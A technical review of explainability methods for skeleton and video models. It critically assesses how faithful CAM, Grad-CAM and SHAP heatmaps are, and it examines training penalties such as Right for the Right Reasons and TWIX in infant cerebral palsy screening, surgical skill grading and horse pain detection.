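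The 557 infants in that dataset came from four countries, with 248 in the United States and 37 in Belgium. If one hospital had more infants with cerebral palsy and filmed from a lower angle, a model could learn to associate the angle with the condition. Its heatmap might then highlight the legs, because the angle changes their apparent length. I know of no sign of this in the results from that dataset.

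*Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition* (Nishida and Ishiguro, 2026) gives direct evidence that body data can reveal where people come from. Nishida and Ishiguro trained emotion models on recordings of 40 Japanese and 34 Taiwanese performers. They tried adding 22 statistics about body contact, computed from the motion-capture markers, and report that these carried a "69.8% country signal". If that figure is the accuracy of telling the two groups apart, it compares with about 54% for always guessing "Japanese". The same motion-capture system recorded all 74 performers, so the equipment can't explain the difference. Adding the statistics made the models slightly worse at recognizing emotions, and the country signal doesn't show that any highlight came from a performer's country.

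### Shifting the highlighted joints

Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen tested whether joint maps identify the joints that affect a model's predictions. They used EfficientGCN, a graph network trained on the NTU actions, and compared CAM and Grad-CAM with random scores. Blanking out joints would have produced impossible bodies, so they moved each joint in a random direction, by the same amount in every frame. The shifts ranged from 2.5 cm, within the camera's usual error, to 80 cm, far outside human anatomy.

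The test has two faithfulness measures. If $f(X)$ is the model's confidence for the original clip and $f(X')$ its confidence after the shift, then

$$\text{PGI} = \text{average of } |f(X) - f(X')| \text{ when the } k \text{ highest-ranked joints move}$$

PGU is the same average when all the other joints move. PGI and PGU are each calculated for every $k$ and summarized as the area under the curve. A good map has a high PGI and a low PGU.

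CAM and Grad-CAM ranked the joints identically, as expected mathematically for a network that ends in an average and a linear layer. For "writing", the action the model recognised worst, the random ranking had a higher PGI than both methods at every shift except 80 cm. For "jump up", the action it recognised best, all three rankings had about the same PGI at the smallest shifts. On PGU, CAM and Grad-CAM did better than random for "writing", but for "jump up" they did so only at shifts of at least 40 cm.

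Pellano and colleagues conclude that these faithfulness measures are unreliable for EfficientGCN, because its confidence barely changed even when the shifts were large. Its confidence may also have barely changed because a constant shift doesn't alter a joint's velocity. EfficientGCN receives velocity as a separate input, so if it relies mainly on velocity, the test leaves its main input unchanged.

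The study also measured stability, or how much the map changes relative to a small change in the input, the model's output or its internal values. CAM and Grad-CAM were much more stable than random scores. But a map that always highlighted the same joints, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable, so stability can't show that a map is faithful. It is useful when the map is already known to be faithful.

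Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, repeated the tests on the cerebral palsy model, which combines 70 graph networks. They used 160 five-second windows from videos the model had classified correctly, and shifted joints by 1% of the infant's height.

| | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PGI** (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
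| **PGU** (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| **Instability relative to position** (lower is better) | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 |

Both methods did better than random on all three measures, so the maps contain some information about what the model uses. But the effect on PGI is small. The areas cover 19 values of $k$, so a PGI of 0.78 corresponds to an average change of about 0.04 in the predicted risk, and the advantage over random is less than 0.005. In one of the ten network designs, the random ranking had a higher PGI (0.762) than CAM (0.680) or Grad-CAM (0.621).

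Grad-CAM was more stable than CAM relative to velocity, and Pellano and colleagues recommend it for finding signs of cerebral palsy in the velocity of joints. The evidence for this recommendation is weak, because testing how the maps respond to velocity requires changing the velocity, and the constant shifts hardly change it. The stability formula therefore divides by a number close to zero, which probably explains why these scores are in the millions.

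### Changing how the joints move

Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, did this with the same model. They selected windows that the model rated confidently, 493 as high risk and 493 as low risk, and identified the joints that CAM and Grad-CAM marked most consistently in each group. These were the joints with high scores for cerebral palsy in the high-risk windows, and those with very low scores in the low-risk windows, which the researchers count as evidence of typical movement.

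They sped up or slowed down the selected joints by replaying the same path at a different pace. Joints in the same body segment changed speed together so that the bones kept their length. The speeds ran from a fifth of the lower end of the range found in the training data to five times its upper end. The table gives the median predicted risk.

| | Highlighted joints | Risk after changing them | Risk after changing the others |
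|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk (0.02), slowed down** | | | |
| CAM | Arms, right leg | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | Right leg, right hip | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| **High risk (0.89), sped up** | | | |
| CAM | Head | Little change | 0.36 to 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | Head, neck, shoulders | Little change | Below 0.20 |

CAM's highlights worked well in low-risk windows, where slowing the highlighted joints raised the predicted risk much more than slowing the other joints. In high-risk windows, both methods highlighted the wrong joints for anyone using the map to see which movements affected the prediction. A clinician who saw the infant's head marked in red might look for abnormal head movements, although the prediction depended much more on the speed of the limbs.

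The comparison is uneven because the head segment has only five of the 19 tracked points, while the other group includes all the limbs. An infant lying on its back may also move its head so little that speeding up the movement changes almost nothing. Speeding up five randomly chosen limb points would be a fairer comparison. The very fast limb movements may also have differed from the model's training data, but that alone doesn't explain why slowing the limbs raised the predicted risk and speeding them up lowered it.

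The head's posture, rather than its speed, could affect the prediction. In a second test, Pellano and colleagues enlarged or reduced the changes in joint angles while keeping the bones the same length. In high-risk windows, changing the highlighted joints again had almost no effect, while larger angle changes in the other joints lowered the risk to about 0.5. Neither test changes a fixed posture, so a head held constantly to one side could still affect the prediction. Alternatively, the graph layers may have carried information about the limbs to the head. The researchers suggest that their changes may not capture the complexity of head movements, or that the model is biased towards the limbs.

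CAM and Grad-CAM are closely related and can make the same mistake. In high-risk windows, their agreement on the head is therefore weaker evidence than the test in which changing the head made little difference. The paper's conclusion that the partial agreement between the two methods suggests both capture important movement cues is too strong for these windows.

### SHAP and joints that move together

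SHAP calculates the contribution of an input feature $i$ as

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their real values. The bracket is the effect of adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the clip and its average output for a set of reference clips.

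Joints that move together make the result hard to interpret. When a patient stands up, the hip and knee straighten at the same time. In the first row of this example, the model can recognise good movement from either joint alone, while in the second row it needs both.

| | Neither joint | Hip only | Knee only | Both | SHAP for hip | SHAP for knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either is enough** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
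| **Both are necessary** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The explanations are identical, but removing the hip would leave the score unchanged in the first case and reduce it to 0 in the second. In a third case, the model could use only the hip, because the hip predicts the grade as well as the knee does in the training data. A faithful map would then mark the hip, even if the physiotherapist's grades were about the knee. All three cases follow from the definition, but it doesn't show how often they occur in real skeleton models.

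*Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (Tempel, Adde and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to two graph networks, one for the NTU actions and one for the infant videos. In its example of an infant with cerebral palsy, the knees and toes had the strongest evidence for the condition at different times, and the head, trunk and pelvis had little influence. The model in the experiments by Pellano and colleagues was sensitive to limb speed, which fits this result better than it fits the highlighted heads. But the example covers one infant and a different network, so it doesn't show that SHAP is generally more faithful.

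To test the SHAP rankings, Tempel and colleagues altered the network's weights for the highest-ranked joints and compared the effect with altering randomly chosen joints. They reduced the weights almost to zero for the infants and used a milder change for the NTU actions. The table shows the share of cases that the network still recognised correctly.

| | Unaltered | Five joints: SHAP order / random | Ten joints: SHAP order / random |
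|---|---|---|---|
| **Cerebral palsy** | 0.944 | 0.515 / 0.696 | 0.372 / 0.612 |
| **Picking something up** | 0.971 | 0.560 / 0.744 | 0.544 / 0.294 |
| **Reading** | 0.797 | 0.371 / 0.483 | 0.086 / 0.089 |
| **Putting on a shoe** | 0.845 | 0.400 / 0.568 | 0.416 / 0.283 |

Altering five joints in SHAP order did more damage than altering five at random in every row, which supports the rankings. With ten joints, random changes did much more damage for two of the actions. Tempel and colleagues describe the random and SHAP-guided ten-joint results as almost the same, which is true only for reading. For picking something up, altering ten random joints did more damage than altering either the ten most important or the ten least important. The damage therefore seems to depend on which joints change together, not just on how important each one is.

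The test also doesn't fully remove a joint. According to the article's formula, the altered weight controls how much of its own value a joint keeps in each layer. The connections to its neighbours stay the same, so information about the joint can still reach the rest of the network. Because the test changes the network and not the recording, it can't show which aspect of a joint's movement mattered.

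### Does smoothing make a map more faithful?

SHAP values can jump from frame to frame, which makes them hard to read. Saleh and Tabatabaei smooth them by replacing each frame's value with the average over a window of $2w + 1$ frames:

$$\tilde{\varphi}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2w+1}\sum_{k=t-w}^{t+w}\varphi_{i,k}$$

Near the start and end of the clip, the average covers only the frames that exist. The model and its predictions stay the same.

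Suppose a fall detector relies on a knee buckling in a single frame, and the SHAP values for the knee over five frames are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. Smoothing them over a three-frame window gives 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. The total is still 9, but two frames that contributed nothing now have the same value as the one that mattered. Saleh and Tabatabaei say in their abstract that smoothing preserves the theoretical properties of SHAP, but one of those properties is that a feature that contributes nothing gets a value of 0. They acknowledge that wide windows can blur short events, and a fall can be very short.

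Smoothing would also make a random map steadier, so steadiness alone isn't evidence of faithfulness. The researchers also tested faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked features first. Smoothed SHAP scored 0.91, ordinary SHAP 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.82. Smoothing might have helped by averaging out errors in the estimated SHAP values. But a smoothed map also tends to rank neighbouring frames together, so masking its top features removes longer stretches of movement. A model can often make up for one missing frame from the frames around it, but not for a longer gap, so the score could improve even if the map was no more accurate.

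Masking replaced a joint's values with zeros, which in this system moves the joint to the hip. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the impossible poses this creates. Slowing the knee's movement during the highlighted frames, and comparing the effect with slowing it at other times, would better test whether the map had found the right moment.

### Three rankings of the same body regions

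Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi compared three ways of measuring how much each body region matters for recognising emotions. They trained new models on one region at a time, replaced regions with zeros in the input to a model trained on the whole body, and used gradients to calculate how sensitive a graph network's output was to small changes in each region. The gradient shares are averages per joint, so a region doesn't get a larger share just for having more joints. The head's share is what remains after subtracting the shares of the other three regions.

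| | Accuracy when trained on this region alone (%) | Accuracy after replacing it with zeros (%) | Share of the gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Torso** | 17.4 | 8.3 | 47.8 |
| **Legs** | 19.2 | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| **Arms and hands** | 20.6 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| **Head** | Not tested | 8.2 | 16.8 |

The torso was the least useful region on its own but had by far the largest gradient. These results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Training on the torso alone measures how much a new model can learn from it, whether or not the original model used that information. Replacing the torso with zeros measures how well the original model performs without it, but here removing any region reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the result mostly shows that the model fails on invalid bodies.

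The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the torso, but not how much the torso varies between emotions. Suppose a score is ten times the torso's value plus the wrist's value. The torso then has 91% of the gradient. But if the torso varies by only 0.01 between two emotions and the wrist by 1, the torso changes the score by 0.1 and the wrist changes it by 1. The map therefore highlights the torso, even though it is mostly the wrist that distinguishes the two emotions.

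Arzate Cruz and colleagues suggest that the graph network may use the torso as a reference for interpreting limb movement. This idea fits their finding that a model trained on the whole upper body reached 23.1%, compared with 20.6% for the arms and hands alone, although the improvement could also have come from the head. Training a model on the arms and torso without the head would separate the two explanations.

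The comparison has other weaknesses. The gradients came from the graph network, while the other two measurements used a simpler model without a graph, so some of the disagreement may be due to the models. The gradients were also calculated for the correct emotion, which the graph network chose only 27% of the time, so most of the maps explain the score for an emotion it did not choose.

Arzate Cruz and colleagues recommend pairing a body heatmap with an intervention or a test on restricted input before treating it as a measure of importance. The infant experiments support this recommendation, since the highlighted heads looked informative until the researchers changed how the heads moved.

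### Highlights that come with an intervention

Nishida and Ishiguro largely followed this approach. They combined 11 emotion models and tested the explanations of one of them in detail. Masking the body parts that the model's saliency map ranked highly reduced its performance, and editing the movement of body parts shifted its predictions in line with the map's ranking. The editing test matters more for the second premise because it changes movement without leaving a gap in the body.

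They also compared the map with descriptions from Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing the qualities of movement. The correlation was 0.50, versus 0.03 for standard measurements of motion. This makes the highlights easier to interpret, but it is mainly evidence that they are plausible.

Nishida and Ishiguro report as a negative result that importance was spread over time instead of concentrated in particular moments. How to interpret this depends on how much of the recording the model receives. They describe the input as a window of 64 frames lasting about 0.53 seconds, but say elsewhere that the model was trained on frames sampled from the full recording. Half a second may be too short to contain a distinct moment. Over a full recording, which typically lasts about seven seconds, an even spread would suggest either that the emotion is visible throughout or that the map can't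 locate it.

In the rehabilitation clinic, a developer could apply the rule by slowing the knee's movement in the recorded coordinates while keeping the leg's length the same. As a control, the developer could make a similar change to the same number of joints that the map doesn't highlight, with a similar amount of movement. If only the change to the knee lowered the grade, the model would be using the knee's movement and not just its position or a gap in the data. The physiotherapist could then grade animations of the same altered skeletons to check whether the model responds to the change as an expert would.

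## Training models to highlight what experts highlight

Developers can also keep the full video as input and use training to discourage the model from relying on the wrong parts of it. An expert marks the relevant region of each training clip, and the training procedure penalises highlights outside that region:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_{i\,\notin\,M}(\text{importance of part } i)^2$$

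Here $M$ is the marked region, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty changes the model itself, unlike masking the finished heatmap. But some versions of the penalty can teach a model to produce highlights that match the experts' without changing what its decisions depend on.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed an early version for neural networks. They were concerned about cases like a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done well in the training data because they had received better care. Their method measures importance by the gradient at each input value and minimises

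$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's confidence in class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second penalises the gradient at every input value $x_{nd}$ that an expert has marked as irrelevant ($A_{nd} = 1$). The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients at irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding them at relevant ones because the gradient at a relevant input can be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

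One test of the method used handwritten digits with a planted cue, a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the cue, because it comes from the network's answers rather than its heatmaps.

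The method may need only a few marked images. In a second test with tiny coloured images, either of two rules was enough to identify the class, and the network always learned the one about the corner pixels. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the other rule. This required marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

$\lambda_1$ is harder to choose than most settings. Developers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this would lead them to choose a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal.

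The argument for the method assumes that the explanations are faithful. If a heatmap is unfaithful, penalising it can miss the shortcut. For example, if the tennis court affected the score but Grad-CAM's averaging left it blank in the heatmap, a penalty on heat there would be zero.

### Pulling a joint's heatmap towards the joint

Guo, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *DPOSE*, use a similar penalty to train a pose estimator that locates drivers' joints in still images. For each joint $k$, they compute a heatmap from the feature maps $f^c$ and the gradients $G^c$ of the model's confidence in that joint:

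$$A_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c G^c \odot f^c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \lVert H_k - \tilde{A}_k\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication, as in HiResCAM, so the map avoids Grad-CAM's averaging fault. $\tilde{A}_k$ is the map rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $H_k$ is a blurred spot centred on the joint's true position. The penalty encourages the map for each joint, such as the left wrist, to highlight the area around that joint.

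On images of four people who were not in the training data, the penalty raised mean average precision, a measure of how well the model finds the joints, from 0.761 to 0.798. When Guo and colleagues also balanced the training data so that rare postures appeared more often, the penalty raised the score less, from 0.824 to 0.836.

It is unusually clear where the highlight should fall in this task because the answer is itself the joint's position, whereas a grade for standing up doesn't correspond to a position in the image. The method could still help skeleton models indirectly if it made a pose estimator less likely to guess a hand's position from the chair, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on a behaviour classifier.

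### Which moments of an operation matter

SAIS, a system built by Kiyasseh and colleagues, grades short clips of surgeons stitching the bladder to the urethra during robot-assisted prostate removal. One version grades needle handling (grasping the needle) and another grades needle driving (pushing it through tissue). In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tested whether SAIS graded different groups of surgeons equally well.

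SAIS turns each frame into a list of numbers and does the same for the optical flow between frames. A transformer then combines the frames with an extra token that gathers information about the whole clip, and SAIS predicts the grade ("low skill" or "high skill") from this token. The explanation is the attention that the token gives each frame in the last layer.

The training set had 912 clips of needle handling and 530 of needle driving from 19 surgeons at the University of Southern California. The researchers also tested the system on clips from 18 surgeons in Gronau, Germany, and five in Houston.

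Two trained raters marked the important moments in the low-skill clips, following written criteria. Needle handling counts as low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Needle driving counts as low skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle at least four times or pulls it back out the way it went in. The raters practised until their marks overlapped by more than 80%. Where they still disagreed, Kiyasseh and colleagues kept only the moments both had marked. About 30% of a typical clip ended up marked.

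The researchers measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters had marked, and recall is the share of marked frames that the system highlighted. The area summarises both over all cut-offs for calling a frame highlighted. Perfect agreement scores 1, while random highlights score about the share of frames the raters marked, roughly 0.3 here. At USC, SAIS scored 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving, which is better than chance but far from perfect.

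### Highlights that suit some surgeons better

Agreement also differed between groups of surgeons. The table gives the approximate scores for needle handling, divided by the size of the patient's prostate.

| | Up to 49 ml | Over 49 ml |
|---|---|---|
| **USC** | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| **Gronau** | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **Houston** | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Kiyasseh and colleagues call such a difference an explanation bias, because surgeons in one group would get less reliable feedback. They also found this bias among medical students practising on a physical model of the bladder, where the highlights matched the marks less well for men.

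The differences between hospitals make it hard to say which surgeons are at a disadvantage. With only five surgeons, the Houston result could depend heavily on one or two of them. The measure can also create a difference. If the raters marked 35% of the frames in one group and 28% in the other, random highlights would score about 0.35 and 0.28, a gap as large as the one at USC. Subtracting each group's chance level would make the comparison fairer.

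A similar problem affects the grades. Kiyasseh and colleagues found that, for needle driving at USC, about 85% of SAIS's "low skill" grades were correct for novices (at most 100 robotic operations) and 75% for experts. In their data, 65% of novices' clips and 45% of experts' clips were low-skill. Given those shares, a system that recognised 80% of low-skill and 80% of high-skill clips in both groups would be right in 88% of its "low skill" grades for novices and 77% for experts. The difference at USC could therefore arise even if the system recognised each skill level equally well in both groups, though a larger share of experts' "low skill" grades would still be wrong. In Houston the pattern was reversed, at 57% for novices and 80% for experts.

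### TWIX

To bring the highlights closer to the raters' marks, Kiyasseh and colleagues developed TWIX, short for "training with explanations". It adds a small network that takes the numbers SAIS has computed for each frame and predicts whether the raters marked that frame. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{skill}} - \sum_t\big[y_t\log\hat{y}_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat{y}_t)\big]$$

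Here $y_t$ is 1 if the raters marked frame $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted importance. The article swaps $y_t$ and $1-y_t$, which would teach the network to give marked frames low scores, but the results suggest this is a misprint. The second error applies only to low-skill clips because the raters marked only those.

After training, users can look at either TWIX's frame scores or SAIS's attention, which the training also changes. For needle handling, both matched the raters more closely than before, including at hospitals that supplied no training data.

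| Agreement, needle handling | USC | Gronau | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention, ordinary training** | 0.488 | 0.629 | 0.551 |
| **Attention, trained with TWIX** | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| **TWIX's frame scores** | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.697 |

Agreement hardly changed for needle driving. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that needle driving varies more, so knowing the important moments in one clip may be of little help in identifying those in another.

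TWIX also improved needle-handling agreement for the worse-off group of surgeons. With surgeons grouped by prostate size, that group's score rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 at USC, from 0.62 to 0.75 in Gronau and from 0.64 to 0.80 in Houston. The starting values don't match the lower scores in the group comparison (0.47 at USC and 0.58 in Houston), so the exact gains are uncertain. These gains also don't show that the gap between the groups narrowed, because the other group may have improved just as much.

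The effect on unfair grades was less consistent. For needle driving at USC, the share of correct "low skill" grades in the worse-off group rose by between 19% and 32%, depending on how Kiyasseh and colleagues grouped the surgeons. With surgeons grouped by prostate size, the gain in Gronau was only 1%, and some results at other hospitals got worse. For needle handling at USC, they compared TWIX with adding more training clips and with first training on about 8 million unlabelled surgical images. Both alternatives reduced wrongly low grades more than TWIX did, but they worsened the problem of wrongly high grades, which TWIX reduced.

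TWIX also made the grades slightly more accurate. The next table gives the probability that SAIS scores a random high-skill clip above a random low-skill one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Accuracy of the grades | USC | Gronau | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needle handling, ordinary training** | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.795 |
| **Needle handling, with TWIX** | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.794 |
| **Needle driving, ordinary training** | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
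| **Needle driving, with TWIX** | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.757 |

### Approved highlights from the wrong cue

It is tempting to conclude from such results that the system now grades surgeons the way experts do:

1. After training, the highlights match the experts' marks.
2. The same network produces the highlights and the grade.

Therefore the grade depends on what the experts marked.

A model can highlight what experts highlight and still base its grade on something else, because one network can use different information for each task. Suppose the rehabilitation clinic trains its model with TWIX, and the physiotherapist marks the moments when each patient rises from the seat. One part of the network could learn to detect rising and produce the highlights, while another learned to detect the walking frame and produce the grade. If every weak patient in the training clips had a walking frame, the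 errors in both the highlights and the grades could fall to zero. Removing the walking frame would change the grade but not the highlights.

TWIX allows this because SAIS does not use the predicted importance to compute the grade. SAIS's attention is more closely tied to the grade, and it also moved towards the raters' marks, which suggests that training changed how the network combines frames. But attention to a video frame doesn't show what information the network used from it. The walking frame may be visible as the patient rises, so the network could be relying on that instead of the patient's movement.

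Ross and colleagues' penalty makes this kind of separation harder, because it acts on the gradients of the prediction itself. It still has a loophole. Let $c$ be 1 if a walking frame is present and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that the model adds

$$\frac{4}{1+e^{-20(c-0.5)}}$$

to the score for "low grade". The walking frame then raises the score by almost 4. But the curve is nearly flat at both 0 and 1, where its gradient is only about 0.004, so the penalty would hardly register the shortcut. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be close to zero far from the point where the model changes its answer. Penalising the effect of actually removing the walking frame would close this loophole, but it would require realistic edited clips.

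Another option is to make the grade depend on the highlights. One network selects the important frames, and a second computes the grade from those frames alone, so the other frames can't affect the grade directly. They could still affect it indirectly, because the selecting network processes the whole clip. For example, it could learn to pick early frames whenever it detects a walking aid, and the second network could learn to use that choice in computing the grade.

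The most direct check is to edit the clips after training and see whether the grade changes. If a clip shows four grasps and an editor cuts out two, the surgeon no longer meets the needle-handling criteria for low skill, so the grade should change. Cutting the same amount of unmarked time would show whether the cuts themselves affected the grade. To test for a hidden shortcut, developers could add a coloured border to the low-skill training clips, train with TWIX, and then put the border on high-skill clips. If the grades fell while the highlights stayed on the same moments, the highlights would not show what the grade depended on.

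### Could a cosmetic change improve the grades?

With TWIX, the grades also became more accurate, even at hospitals that supplied no training data. If training had only made the highlights look better, accuracy should have stayed the same, so the improvement is good evidence that TWIX changed how the system computes its grades. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that focusing on the frames experts consider relevant makes the system less likely to rely on unreliable ones.

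The results fit that explanation poorly. Accuracy improved most for needle driving, where agreement with the raters hardly changed, and very little for needle handling, where agreement rose a lot. If better-placed highlights had caused the improvement, a larger gain for needle handling would be more likely.

The gains at the three hospitals don't suggest that TWIX removed a shortcut specific to USC either. Removing such a shortcut should help most at the other hospitals and might reduce accuracy at USC. For needle driving, the gain was 0.028 at USC, 0.037 in Gronau and 0.029 in Houston. SAIS was 0.094 less accurate in Houston than at USC before TWIX and 0.093 less accurate afterwards.

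More likely, the marks gave the network extra information. An ordinary label records only that a clip shows low skill, while the marks also record when the surgeon made the mistakes, which should help the network learn to recognise them. Kiyasseh and colleagues compare TWIX to multi-task learning, in which training on a second task can improve performance on the first. TWIX would then be worth using even if its highlights did not explain the grades. Repeating the training with marks at random moments would show whether their timing matters or whether any second task helps.

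### When the experts are unsure

Veterinarians who judge pain in horses have no standard comparable to the written rules and grasp counts available to the surgical raters. In *Sharing pain*, Broomé, Ask and colleagues (2022) compared veterinarians' judgements with those of a network. They trained the network on videos of six horses with brief acute pain, caused by a pressure cuff or an irritant on the skin, and tested it on other horses with milder pain from an injection into a leg joint. The labels for the test horses came from three raters who scored each horse's pain just before or after filming.

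The network and 27 veterinarians judged the same 25 five-second clips. The network got 19 right (76%), while the veterinarians averaged 51%, about the same as guessing. The veterinarians did especially badly on horses labelled as free of pain.

Broomé and colleagues listed the signs visible in each clip, including backward-pointing ears, which veterinarians regard as a sign of pain. Counting their clip-by-clip results gives this comparison:

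| | Ears back (14 clips) | Ears not back (11 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled as pain** | 8 | 5 |
| **Most veterinarians judged as pain** | 14 | 5 |
| **Network judged as pain** | 8 | 5 |

Most veterinarians saw pain whenever the ears were back, although ears were back almost as often in clips labelled pain-free. The network's answers were less closely tied to the ears. Its four most confident correct "no pain" answers were all for horses with their heads upright, which suggests that it used head position. No one tested this by changing the head position, so the network may have used another cue.

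Training the network to highlight the ears could therefore have made it agree more with veterinarians but detect pain less well. The comparison was small, and it put the veterinarians at a disadvantage, because they normally know the horse's history and watch for longer than five seconds. The labels are also uncertain, since a horse may not have shown pain during the selected clip. The network's lead may not hold on other clips, since its F1 score was 76.0 on these but only 58.2 on the full collection.

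Experts who disagree about the signs of pain may still agree about what is irrelevant. In one clip, the network wrongly predicted pain with almost complete confidence, and the Grad-CAM map partly highlighted a person standing nearby. An expert could mark that person as irrelevant, and Ross and colleagues' method could use the mark in training without anyone deciding which part of the horse matters.

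Ross and colleagues also describe a method for cases where experts can't mark anything. It trains one network, then trains another with a penalty on the inputs that had the largest gradients in the first, so that the second has to rely on something else. Repeating this produces several networks that use different evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained without squares, although nobody had marked the squares. They suggest that an expert could choose among the networks by inspecting their explanations. For horses, that choice would again depend on the veterinarians' uncertain judgement, so it would be safer to choose by accuracy on new horses in which the researchers had induced the pain.
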